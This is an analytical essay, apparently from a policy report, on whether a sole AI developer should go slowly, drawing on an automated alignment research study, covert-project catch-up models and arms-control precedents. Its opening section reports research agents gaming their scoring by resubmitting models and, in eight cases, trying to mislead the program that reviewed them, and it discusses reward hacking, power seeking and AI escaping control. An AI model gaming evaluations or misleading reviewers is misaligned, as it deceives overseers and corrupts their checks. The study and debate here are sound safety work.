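*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how much AI can help with alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that make other models behave better. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

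They chose ten kinds of failure. Four involve honesty: going along with a user's false belief (sycophancy), saying something the model knows is false when under pressure (deception), making claims that a source does not support (hallucination), and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. In two others, people manipulate the model by disguising a harmful request (jailbreaks) or hiding instructions in material it reads (prompt injection). The remaining four are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, and reward hacking, which is exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

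Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, choose a method and describe it in a short paper before getting any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests and posted the result for the other agents to read. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use any test data.

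The score measured how far training had closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. A model that rose from 40 per cent on a test to 70 per cent had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests so that the total was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them, which meant an agent could not do well by specialising in a single test. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

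For all ten failures, the agents' leading method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had trained.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

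This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their advantage will be luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. They also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. On these problems, at least, the agents did not seem to need guidance from experienced researchers.

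Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether alignment research needs better models. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score in an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 per cent. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. A developer may therefore be able to make a model safer using one that is no more capable, although this was a single early test that covered only the same ten failures.

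These results make alignment research look less dependent on future models than it did before, but they do not show that a long pause would be useful. The agents took hours to make progress, so a developer does not need extra years for problems of this kind. It might need them for the problems that Chen and colleagues list as beyond their method. Some failures have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that these difficulties will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to get feedback on.

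Giving alignment research time to get ahead is a good argument for going slowly, and a developer without rivals could act on it. If an experiment on a system's long-term behaviour takes three months, the developer can hold capabilities where they are until it ends. A company in a race would be under pressure to build the next system before the results came in.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. They note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The work also had clear tests. There are no tests for the questions Plan A most needs answered, so people have to judge that research by reading it, and an agent that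 set out to deceive them would have a much better chance of succeeding.

### How much safety a year buys

No experiment can yet measure how much an extra year would reduce the risk of AI takeover, so the available figures are judgements. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI control, sorted possible futures by the political will to deal with misalignment. He gave lower estimates of takeover risk for the futures that leave more time to work on the problem. Such estimates help make an expert's assumptions explicit, but they are not independent evidence that extra time helps, because they assume it does.

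The benefit of a pause depends on when alignment research makes progress. A careful developer might remove half the risk in the first six months, by running tests it would otherwise have skipped, and another quarter over the next ten years. MacAskill's short pauses would then secure most of the benefit. But perhaps nothing will make much difference until somebody discovers a new theory of how to build AI, 30 years from now. In that case, even a 20-year pause would be nearly worthless. People who agree that more time is better can therefore disagree widely about how long a sole developer should pause.

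### Using the time to make people more intelligent

If alignment is too hard for the people now working on it, and AI is too dangerous to help them, another possibility is to wait for more intelligent people. A commenter asked the AI Futures Project why it had not included human intelligence enhancement in Plan S, the scenario's longer option. A member of the project replied that enhancement was only one of several ways the world could become better prepared, along with reliable lie detectors, a public better at judging evidence, and rules that put the burden of proof on developers. Enhancement could also backfire, because the enhanced people might race to build superintelligence and get there sooner.

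The commenter thought the alternatives were much weaker. They argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, or about 45 points, people would probably never notice that superintelligence was dangerous, so raising IQ by the same amount might reveal options nobody can see now. The commenter also suspected that we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Building superintelligence before enhancing human intelligence would then be like making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

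The project's member had assumed that the proposal was for a small number of exceptional children, and thought that raising the whole world's intelligence by that much would take far too long. The member considered it almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60, since most people find the idea abhorrent and would not change their minds until the first enhanced children had grown up. Moreover, many people at the leading AI companies are already highly intelligent, and this has not stopped them from trying to build superintelligence.

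A few enhanced researchers might be enough for alignment, and they could arrive sooner. One participant had co-written a proposal to raise adults' intelligence by editing their genes, but now considered it very over-optimistic. The same participant thought genetic changes made before birth were quite likely to work within a couple of decades. Another expected such changes to raise intelligence by at least two standard deviations in the first generation, and quite possibly by three to six.

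Even these hopeful forecasts imply a wait of decades. If the technique worked in 2046, the first children would be old enough to start a research career in about 2070. A 20-year delay that began now would end around when they were born. Enhancement could make MIRI's kind of halt more productive if the halt lasted most of a lifetime, but it gives a sole developer no reason to choose a delay of 10 or 20 years.

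### Problems a monopoly could create

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a sole developer's researchers would use extra time as well as researchers at several companies would. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they might not, because centralised and secretive research may be less inventive. But a ban on training advanced models need not cover alignment research. Universities and independent groups could continue to study older models, and the developer could let some of them examine its newest ones. MAGIC's network of laboratories would also partly address the concern.

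Automated researchers may not make alignment research more varied. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy had the model learn from its own better answers, and 95 per cent of the methods for reducing power seeking trained it to prefer one kind of answer to another. The agents had mostly followed the dominant approach in the published research. This did not seem to hurt their results, since groups that explored a wider range of ideas did no better. When Chen and colleagues forced some agents to try more novel methods, the resulting models did much better in the behavioural audit for power seeking but worse in the one for sycophancy.

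Research on well-measured problems may not need much variety, because tests expose bad ideas quickly. Variety is likely to matter more where there are no tests and a whole field could be making the same mistake. If every laboratory in a network used the same AI model as its researcher, all the teams might share the same habits. Sharing results still seems to help. When the agents working on sycophancy could no longer read one another's findings, they closed 17 per cent of the gap instead of 23 per cent, although each condition was run only once.

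A second difficulty is that safety work can increase capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a better understanding of how models work may suggest ways to train them more cheaply. A member of the AI Futures Project thought it was probably impossible to solve alignment without some algorithmic progress as a side effect. This makes it harder to slow capabilities without slowing everything, because a developer that banned all research with any effect on capabilities would have to ban much of its safety work.

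When safety research also improves capabilities, a sole developer can offset the gain in its own models. If a safety method makes training twice as efficient, the developer can halve the compute for its next model and end up with about the same capabilities. A company with rivals would be more likely to use the same compute to build a stronger model. But once outsiders know the method, nobody can take it back, and an illicit competitor could use it.

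Secrecy is the obvious protection, and one participant in the discussion of Plan A would require security clearances for advanced AI research and make disclosure a serious crime. A member of the project replied that restricting what researchers can say would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the developers' arguments that their systems are safe. Plan A instead calls for publishing the research, partly because companies will invest less in new methods if their competitors can copy them. That reason for publishing would not apply to a sole developer, which would have no lawful competitors. It would have to weigh the help it could get from outside critics against the help its publications would give to lawbreakers.

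The most serious difficulty is that researchers have no agreed test for when alignment is solved. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes auditing a model during training with several methods at once. If the auditors find signs of misalignment, the developers look for the cause, undo as much of the training as necessary and try again. They repeat this until the system "appears, as best we can tell, to be well aligned". If they keep failing in the same way, they change their plans and try to explain why the problem seems intractable.

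This is a sensible way to use the tests that exist, but it relies on auditors noticing what is wrong. The developers also try again after each failed audit, so they may eventually end up with a system whose faults the audits happen to miss. A company in a race is likely to stop testing too early, while a sole developer could keep testing for too long, because a cautious director can always find a reason for one more audit and no competitor's product will show that the caution was unnecessary. Setting out in advance what evidence would be enough could help, but people would still have to agree on it.

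MAGIC demands proof of safety, which would settle the matter, but no one yet knows how to provide it. Until someone does, the demand could keep the developer at its starting point indefinitely. In Plan A, people give AI systems control of the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, once they are very certain that those systems are fully aligned. Alexander argues that the remaining work on superintelligence could then safely take until 2100 if necessary, because the systems would prevent the wars and broken agreements that make a long delay risky. But this removes the time pressure only after people have decided, without an agreed test, that an AI system is safe enough to trust with nuclear weapons.

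## Whether a slow legal route invites illicit competitors

If the sole permitted developer spends years on tests, illicit competitors have those same years to overtake it. Critics of going slowly often conflate this with a second claim, that slowness gives people more reason to break the ban. The two claims need separate evidence, because a government could have plenty of time to build advanced AI without wanting to, or badly want to and run out of time.

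### A violator's choice

A government considering breaking the ban has to weigh the prize for being first (V), its chance of succeeding before anyone stops it (p), the penalty if it fails (F), and the benefits it would give up by leaving the legal route (B). It does better by breaking the ban if pV − (1 − p)F > B, or equivalently if p > (B + F)/(V + F).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100, the penalty is 20 and the legal benefits are worth 5. The government then gains by breaking the ban if its chance of success is above 21 per cent. Doubling the penalty raises this threshold to 32 per cent. If the penalty stays at 20 but the legal programme goes so slowly that it has almost nothing to share, and the benefits fall to 1, the threshold drops to 17.5 per cent.

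The value of the prize depends on what the violator expects its own system to do. A government that thinks half of all successful attempts would end in disaster, and values a disaster at 0, should value the prize at 50 instead of 100, which raises its threshold to 36 per cent. A company may not discount the prize for disaster in this way. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted MIRI's proposed agreement for a halt, points out that companies outside the agreement would make huge profits if they succeeded but would never have to pay for the damage if their system killed everyone.

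People who discussed Plan A disagreed about how far fear would restrain governments. One thought that if America and China were worried enough to sign such a deal, neither would want a covert project. Another replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain an advantage by going a little above it. The reply is convincing for small violations, but less so for an attempt to build superintelligence, because a violator that shares the fear would be risking its own survival.

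A penalty also has to be credible. The MIRI team expects other countries to sabotage a project that tries to reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. But if those countries have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work, they may leave the agreement and join the race.

### How long it takes to catch up

Effective compute is the amount of physical compute a developer has, multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Let G be the sole developer's initial advantage in effective compute, g the factor by which the illicit competitor's effective compute grows each year, and h the same factor for the sole developer. The gap shrinks by a factor of g/h each year, so it closes after

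T = ln G / ln(g/h) years.

If the competitor starts 200 times behind (G = 200), the results are as follows.

| Competitor's yearly growth (g) | Developer stands still (h = 1) | Developer doubles each year (h = 2) | Developer triples each year (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 years | Never | Never |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 13.1 years | Never |
| 10 | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 60 | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

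This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody can measure G for a project that does not exist, and real growth rates would change from year to year. Under the formula, the developer's pace matters most when the competitor grows slowly. If the competitor triples its effective compute every year, standing still instead of doubling gives up more than eight years, but if the competitor multiplies it by 60, no pace in the table gains the developer more than about six months.

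The competitor reaches any given capability at the same time whether or not the developer stands still. If g is 3, it matches the developer's present systems in 4.8 years. By then, a developer that doubled its effective compute each year would have 28 times as much as the competitor, while one that stood still would be level. How much this lead matters depends on the danger. A developer that is far ahead may be able to defend the world against a hostile government's AI. But if any superintelligence built with present methods would escape human control, as MIRI's researchers believe, being ahead when somebody else builds one may not help.

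However, going slowly also slows competitors, because they learn from the leader. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing America slows China too. In the formula, lowering h also lowers g. If the developer stops doubling and stands still, and the competitor's growth falls from 3 to 1.5 as a result, T stays at 13.1 years and the developer has lost nothing. Such a large fall seems optimistic, at least at first, because the competitor would still have everything the developer had already published or leaked. Kokotajlo gives no figure for the effect.

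The time needed to catch up also affects the violator's choice, because a longer project is more likely to be discovered. Suppose the chance of discovery is one in five each year and discovery ends the project. If the developer stood still, the violator would need 4.8 years to catch up and would have a 34 per cent chance of finishing. If the developer doubled its effective compute each year, the violator would need 13.1 years and would have a 5 per cent chance. Under the first set of invented values above, where the threshold was 21 per cent, the government would break the ban in the first case and obey it in the second. A developer's slowness can therefore give others a motive to break the ban as well as an opportunity, even if nobody resents the developer for being slow.

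### Why the AI Futures Project expects a longer wait

The AI Futures Project has estimated how large a covert project could be under Plan A and how long it would take. It assumed several lawful developers, so its estimates apply only indirectly to a sole developer.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. If China hid all the rest and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need an estimated "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. In the project's modelling, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with 80 per cent confidence, without giving America unambiguous evidence. One branch of the scenario follows a covert effort with about 500,000 H100 equivalents, when the world has about 200 million.

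Those figures make G equal to 400. If g is 3 and the target stays fixed, the formula gives 5.5 years, about half the project's answer. A baffled reader of the scenario asked a related question about why the covert project would take more than ten years to do one year of work. The deal takes effect about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence, yet the covert project seemed to need until about 2044.

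A member of the project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. About half of the 200 million chips are doing AI research when the deal is made. If methods never improved, 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do the calculations that 100 million do in one year. This overstates the difficulty, because rival companies duplicate much of each other's work. Another estimate from the project gives the covert project about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, so one year's work would take 30 years. Better methods would shorten that time.

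The formula overstates how quickly a covert project would catch up, because it assumes that the project's effective compute triples every year, however few chips it has. Closing a 400-fold gap in 13 years requires growth of only about 1.6 times a year. There are several reasons to expect the project to grow slowly. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a project with few chips also improves its methods slowly. It has little chance of adding to its hidden stock once inspectors are tracking new chips. Plan A also deliberately improves lawful AI mainly by using more compute, because new methods spread to covert projects and chips do not. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. If so, a small project could use little of what it learned from larger ones.

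The decade in *Introducing Plan A* also has a later endpoint than the formula. The formula gives the time to match a rival's effective compute, whereas the decade runs until an intelligence explosion has produced a decisive advantage.

Some of these reasons would apply to a sole developer, which could also rely on compute and keep its new methods secret. But a developer that stopped improving its AI would lose one of Plan A's protections, the growing strength of lawful AI. A member of the project made this point about a stricter plan in which governments dismantle the chip industry. In the member's example, a covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little advantage under Plan A, but might be dangerous in 2040 if everyone else had given up AI. By then, the covert project could have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years away from fully automating AI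 research.

The person who had suggested dismantling the industry was less worried. They believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use and that a covert project could not replace them. They also thought espionage was over 70 per cent likely to uncover the project. Even if the project succeeded, they argued, its AI would have no large robot economy or stock of compute to take over, and building them would be visible. Chip failure is the strongest of these points, because a project that needs 13 years would struggle to finish if most of its fixed stock of chips failed within five.

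The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It considers the collapse or serious weakening of the deal much more likely, at about 50 per cent. It acknowledges that its team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and that substantial uncertainty remains.

### What could make the wait shorter

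Chip smuggling provides some evidence of how many chips could escape control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That was roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. Nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents appear in criminal indictments and investigative journalism, although most of those allegations are unproven. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000, falls within that interval.

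Smugglers have therefore already moved more chips than the 500,000 in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and those chips make up a share of the world's stock about 12 times as large. If a covert project in 2029 had 3 per cent of 200 million chips, G would be 33, and with g at 3 the project would match a frozen target in 3.2 years instead of 5.5. But the chips in Epoch's estimate went to many buyers, and a covert project would have to bring them together. Selling the chips is also legal within China. Smugglers would find a worldwide ban enforced by Chinese inspectors much harder to evade than export controls that China opposes.

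Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold a year to about 60-fold, a wider spread than estimates of smuggling. The low figures generally come from long-term trends in the compute needed to train language models to a given standard. The high ones tend to come from recent models that match an earlier leader's performance, so they include what followers gain from knowing what the leader did. An illicit competitor would also be a follower, which is a reason to take the high estimates seriously. However, recent followers have had large clusters for experiments and could learn from the leaders' products and publications. A small illicit project would have fewer chips, and if the permitted developer stood still, the project would have nothing new to copy from it.

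If a covert project could multiply its effective compute by 60 each year, it would catch up with the sole developer in less than two years, whichever pace in the table the developer chose. The developer could not protect its position by going a little faster, and its monopoly would depend on inspectors finding the project.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an illicit competitor a starting point that no later ban can take away. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the best of them between about three months and a year behind the leading closed models. This short lag is worrying, but a covert project could be further behind, because the companies that make open-weight models have large legal supplies of compute, and training a better model takes far more compute than running a finished one. A ban that also covered the release of new open-weight models would stop competitors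 from getting a better starting point every few months.

A covert project might also use lawful AI systems to do its research. The reader baffled by the long wait asked what would prevent this, since advanced AI is in wide use by then. Members of the AI Futures Project expect the people monitoring those systems to notice if anyone used them to advance AI. Slow release would help a sole developer prevent such use, because the developer would have fewer users to monitor and could keep its best AI researchers inside the laboratory.

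When the ban begins may matter as much as any of these estimates. A member of the AI Futures Project worries much more about covert projects if the deal starts deep into an intelligence explosion, because a violator then has less work left to do. This counts against MacAskill's plan to save pauses until AI can do research. In every row of the table, his pauses are too short for a competitor 200 times behind to catch up during one, but a competitor that had already copied an automated researcher might not be that far behind.

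### Whether restraint creates a motive

A change in American export controls provides a rare direct test of whether people turn to illegal sources when they lose legal ones. In April 2025, the American government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls and popular in China. According to the *Financial Times*, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between then and July. When America lifted the restriction that month, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, although Epoch AI does not know whether it recovered after China restricted H20 imports. The buyers were not necessarily trying to build the world's most advanced AI, but the episode suggests that fewer people break the rules when they have a good legal alternative.

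A sole developer's equivalent of the H20 would be the products it lets others use. Few hospitals, companies and poorer governments will have much to gain from an illicit competitor if the developer offers them useful systems while holding back the most dangerous capabilities, but more of them might support one if it offers nothing for 20 years.

Withholding a finished system creates a different motive. In testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) argued that China used to have limited reasons to steal AI, but that this was changing because the leading models had begun to provide an advantage in cybersecurity. For example, he said China would have to steal Mythos, an Anthropic model that outsiders could not try, to find out what it could do. Companies with such models also have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which makes them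 more attractive targets.

Lohn's argument is about slow release. It does not apply to a developer that has chosen not to build the next system, because there is no model to steal. A sole developer that builds quickly and releases slowly would create the largest motive for theft. It could reduce that motive by letting foreign inspectors test the model, but each visit would create a security risk.

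Restraint can also make other countries less anxious. A government outside the agreement may start its own project because it fears that the sole developer's members will soon dominate it. If inspectors can confirm that the developer has paused, that government has less reason to hurry. Without that confirmation, a suspicious government may assume that the developer is secretly continuing.

### Celera and the Human Genome Project

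The Human Genome Project shows how a slow public programme can attract a competitor. It began in 1990 as an international effort to read all of human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. By 1998 it had completed only a few per cent of the sequence. That May, the geneticist Craig Venter and a manufacturer of laboratory equipment announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the cost.

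The public project sped up. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a charity that paid for much of the British work, doubled its support. By the autumn, the project's American leaders had moved the completion date forward to 2003 and planned to produce a rough draft first, which they later moved forward too. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003. It would probably have sped up somewhat anyway, because sequencing machines were improving quickly.

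Those machines also help explain why Celera entered when it did. The public project was slow and had not finished sequencing the genome, and the new technology made it cheap enough for a company to try. During a long pause in AI development, a more efficient training method could likewise make it affordable for a competitor to enter. Celera also used the data that the public project's scientists posted online every day, so the slow programme was helping its competitor catch up.

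But Celera was a lawful competitor. It could raise money and hire scientists openly, and it faced no penalty if it failed (F = 0 in the violator's choice). An illicit competitor would have to do both in secret and would have to fear sanctions or sabotage. Sequencing the genome faster also did little harm. The public project responded sensibly to competition by deciding to publish a rough draft first, but a sole developer of advanced AI that lowered its standards after hearing of a competitor could cause the catastrophe it was founded to prevent.

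### The Soviet biological weapons programme

One precedent for secret violation is the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet government was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet soon after signing it greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments suspected a violation but had no detailed inside account until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

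The Soviet programme had lasted almost 20 years under the treaty, longer than most of the times in the table above. A penalty was unlikely because the treaty provided no inspectors. The programme may have looked more valuable because America had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, which would have given the Soviet Union an advantage no rival shared. Fear also seems to have played a part. One senior official in the programme later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their former sites in 1991.

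The convention had no legal route to biological weapons, fast or slow, so the Soviet government was not reacting to delay, and its violation is not evidence that a slow legal route invites violation. The case shows that a ban does not remove the motive to do what it forbids, and that one of the ban's founders may violate it. For a sole developer, the most dangerous illicit competitor could be a member state whose scientists work inside the project.

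The comparison is weakest on detection. A biological weapons programme can use much of the same equipment as ordinary medical research, whereas training advanced AI currently takes a great deal of electricity and large numbers of specialised chips from very few factories. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Detection will become harder if better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs, so an AI ban that lasts for decades could become more like the biological weapons convention.

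The Sverdlovsk accident is also a reason to worry about the safety of covert projects. A secret project cannot ask outside experts to check its precautions, and it has a reason to conceal its accidents. If a covert AI project overtook a careful sole developer, the resulting system would probably be less safe and its owner less accountable.

### Making violation harder and less attractive

Regulators could respond to better methods by lowering the legal limit on training runs, as MAGIC proposes. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the limit to a third each year to stop the most capable legal system from improving. MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. An H100 performs very roughly 10²² operations in a year of training, so one chip could reach the lower limit in about five months. No regulator could monitor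 every machine that powerful. MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher and would take about six years longer to fall to the same level.

The calculation assumes that every improvement works as well on small runs as on large ones, which is probably false, so the real deadline may be much later. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that there is a deadline. Alexander argues that once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few computers. He expects this to become a pressing problem within a few decades and thinks that stopping it altogether could take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

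Regulators would also need to change the limit quickly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal would let a technical body immediately adjust the FLOP limit, the size of chip cluster the rules cover and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would endanger security. The change would last 30 days unless the agreement's council objected.

The same proposal is meant to make compliance more valuable. Members could use the coalition's chips, under supervision, for socially beneficial work, and wealthier members would help poorer ones with technology and costs. Members would also refuse to import AI services from countries that stayed outside. Access to chips raises B in the violator's choice, and losing that access increases the penalty for breaking the rules. This remedy depends on the coalition having something useful to offer, so it works better for a developer that is slow only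 with dangerous capabilities than for one that is slow with everything.

If a country carried on regardless, the MIRI team proposes sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, and finally seizing or disabling its hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries have dealt with states seeking nuclear weapons. North Korea, however, built the bomb despite severe sanctions. Other countries have so far been able to live with that, but MIRI believes the world could not survive one successful project to build superintelligence.

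The team's best argument is that the coalition need not include the whole world. American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' smallest features, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for their memory. The team thinks that if America, China and their close allies took part, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce the most advanced AI hardware. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The team accepts that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects that this would take many years for a country with few chips.

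China's membership therefore matters much more than most other countries'. China has a large stock of chips and is trying to reproduce every stage of chipmaking, although the team says progress is slow. Any member with that many chips would also be dangerous if it left the coalition. The MIRI proposal would require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, but a government that had decided to race would have little reason to cooperate.

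### Open or restricted research

People who want to slow illicit competitors disagree about whether AI research should be public. Under the MIRI proposal, member countries would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad could still be arrested. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, to keep them from taking their skills to a country outside the agreement. This would make them more expensive for anyone else to hire.

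In the discussion of Plan A, one supporter of restrictions quoted Steven Byrnes's argument that the most important advances will come from researchers who experiment on small models and publish the results. Byrnes wrote that once they had found and developed a new approach, tens of thousands of groups and individuals would probably be able to train a superintelligence. If he is right, controlling large data centres is not enough to stop illicit competitors, and a programme that publishes its research could give them the methods they need.

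Plan A accepts that new methods will reach covert projects and tries to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy. A better algorithm is easy to share, but a huge collection of training exercises or a technique that only works on a very large cluster is much less useful to a small project. The plan also relies on openness to reveal violations, because foreign researchers can see what each country's companies are doing.

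Another participant raised a problem with restricted research. Suppose American and Chinese officials monitor each other's laboratories but keep what they learn from the public, and someone then discovers a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Secrecy would keep the method from amateurs, but both governments would know about it, and they would be better able than anyone else to run a covert project. The supporter of restrictions agreed that this would be very bad news and thought the main benefit of secrecy was delaying the discovery.

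A sole developer would have the same problem if scientists from every member state could see its methods. It could divide the work so that few of them knew a complete training method, though this would somewhat slow research and reduce the members' trust. It could still publish the results of its safety tests and let outsiders question them, since evidence that a model deceives its users would help a competitor much less than instructions for training the model. Whether to publish an alignment method that also makes training more efficient would be harder to decide, because the method could make an illicit competitor's system both safer and quicker to build.

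## Whether political support outlasts a slow programme

Inspections, sanctions and the sole developer's budget all depend on continued government support. If the AI Futures Project's 50 per cent chance that its deal would collapse or seriously weaken is spread evenly over 2030 to 2040, the risk is about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of losing support before the end is 3 per cent for a six-month pause and 75 per cent for ControlAI's 20-year delay. Political risk jumps at elections and in crises, and the estimate is for a deal that permits many companies, but any yearly risk accumulates over a long programme in much the same way.

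### How support erodes

When governments ban all but one AI developer, rival companies lose their main business, chipmakers lose customers and investors lose money, perhaps within weeks, but the people whom the ban saves from a catastrophe never find out. Small groups with large, certain losses tend to lobby harder than large groups with uncertain gains, and the AI industry has won such fights before. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives the example of Nvidia, which by his account successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

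Even if a slow programme succeeded completely, its success would be hard to see. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might have misread the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the money had been wasted.

A slow developer would also have trouble defending its record. In the project's eighth year, its director might have to tell a parliamentary committee that the staff have rejected four designs and released nothing. The test results for those designs may be the best argument for the project, but the director may have to keep them secret because they could help an illicit competitor. Anyone on the committee could still point out what the project has cost.

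Opponents would have several ways to challenge the programme. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises Plan A for imagining that an alarmed president could quickly bind America to a decade-long international regime. The country's laboratories and data centres are privately owned, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts rule on property and constitutional claims. A monopoly would need more from owners, Congress and the courts than Plan A does, because it would close businesses that Plan A only regulates.

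Support could also grow. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz's survey of responses to the plan, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that attempting it could still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down altogether. A sole developer that discovered alarming behaviour could gain support in the same way if it was free to publish its findings.

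### Agreements that outlived governments, and some that did not

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which America and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, cut their long-range nuclear arsenals. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, but Russia carried on with the treaty, which was in force from 1994 to 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. The two treaties lasted through five changes of party in the White House. *Introducing Plan A* notes that Russia suspended New START in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and that the treaty expired in 2026.

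New START was already weak by 2023. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty also allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments agreed in 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. Even without the war in Ukraine, they would have needed a new treaty by 2026.

The Iran nuclear deal failed much faster. In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its production of enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave it without anyone's approval. One of Trump's complaints was that several of the limits would expire. Iran began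 exceeding them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium close to the level needed for a weapon.

The government that left the nuclear deal was not the one whose programme it restrained. A sole developer could lose a founding member in the same way, after an election that had little to do with AI. The arrangement that remained could be more dangerous than no agreement at all.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had even weaker safeguards. America, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they signed no treaty and allowed no inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared America free to resume after giving notice. Relations worsened when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960, and again over Berlin in the summer of 1961. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed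 testing with almost no warning. It exploded more than 50 devices by the end of the year, including the most powerful bomb ever detonated.

America resumed nuclear testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did in 1961, and more tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. Soviet scientists must have spent months preparing for their series while the moratorium held. Untested designs had accumulated during the moratorium, and the side that was ready to test them gained most when it ended. But in 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, so a collapse need not end cooperation for good, though with AI there might not be two years in which to recover.

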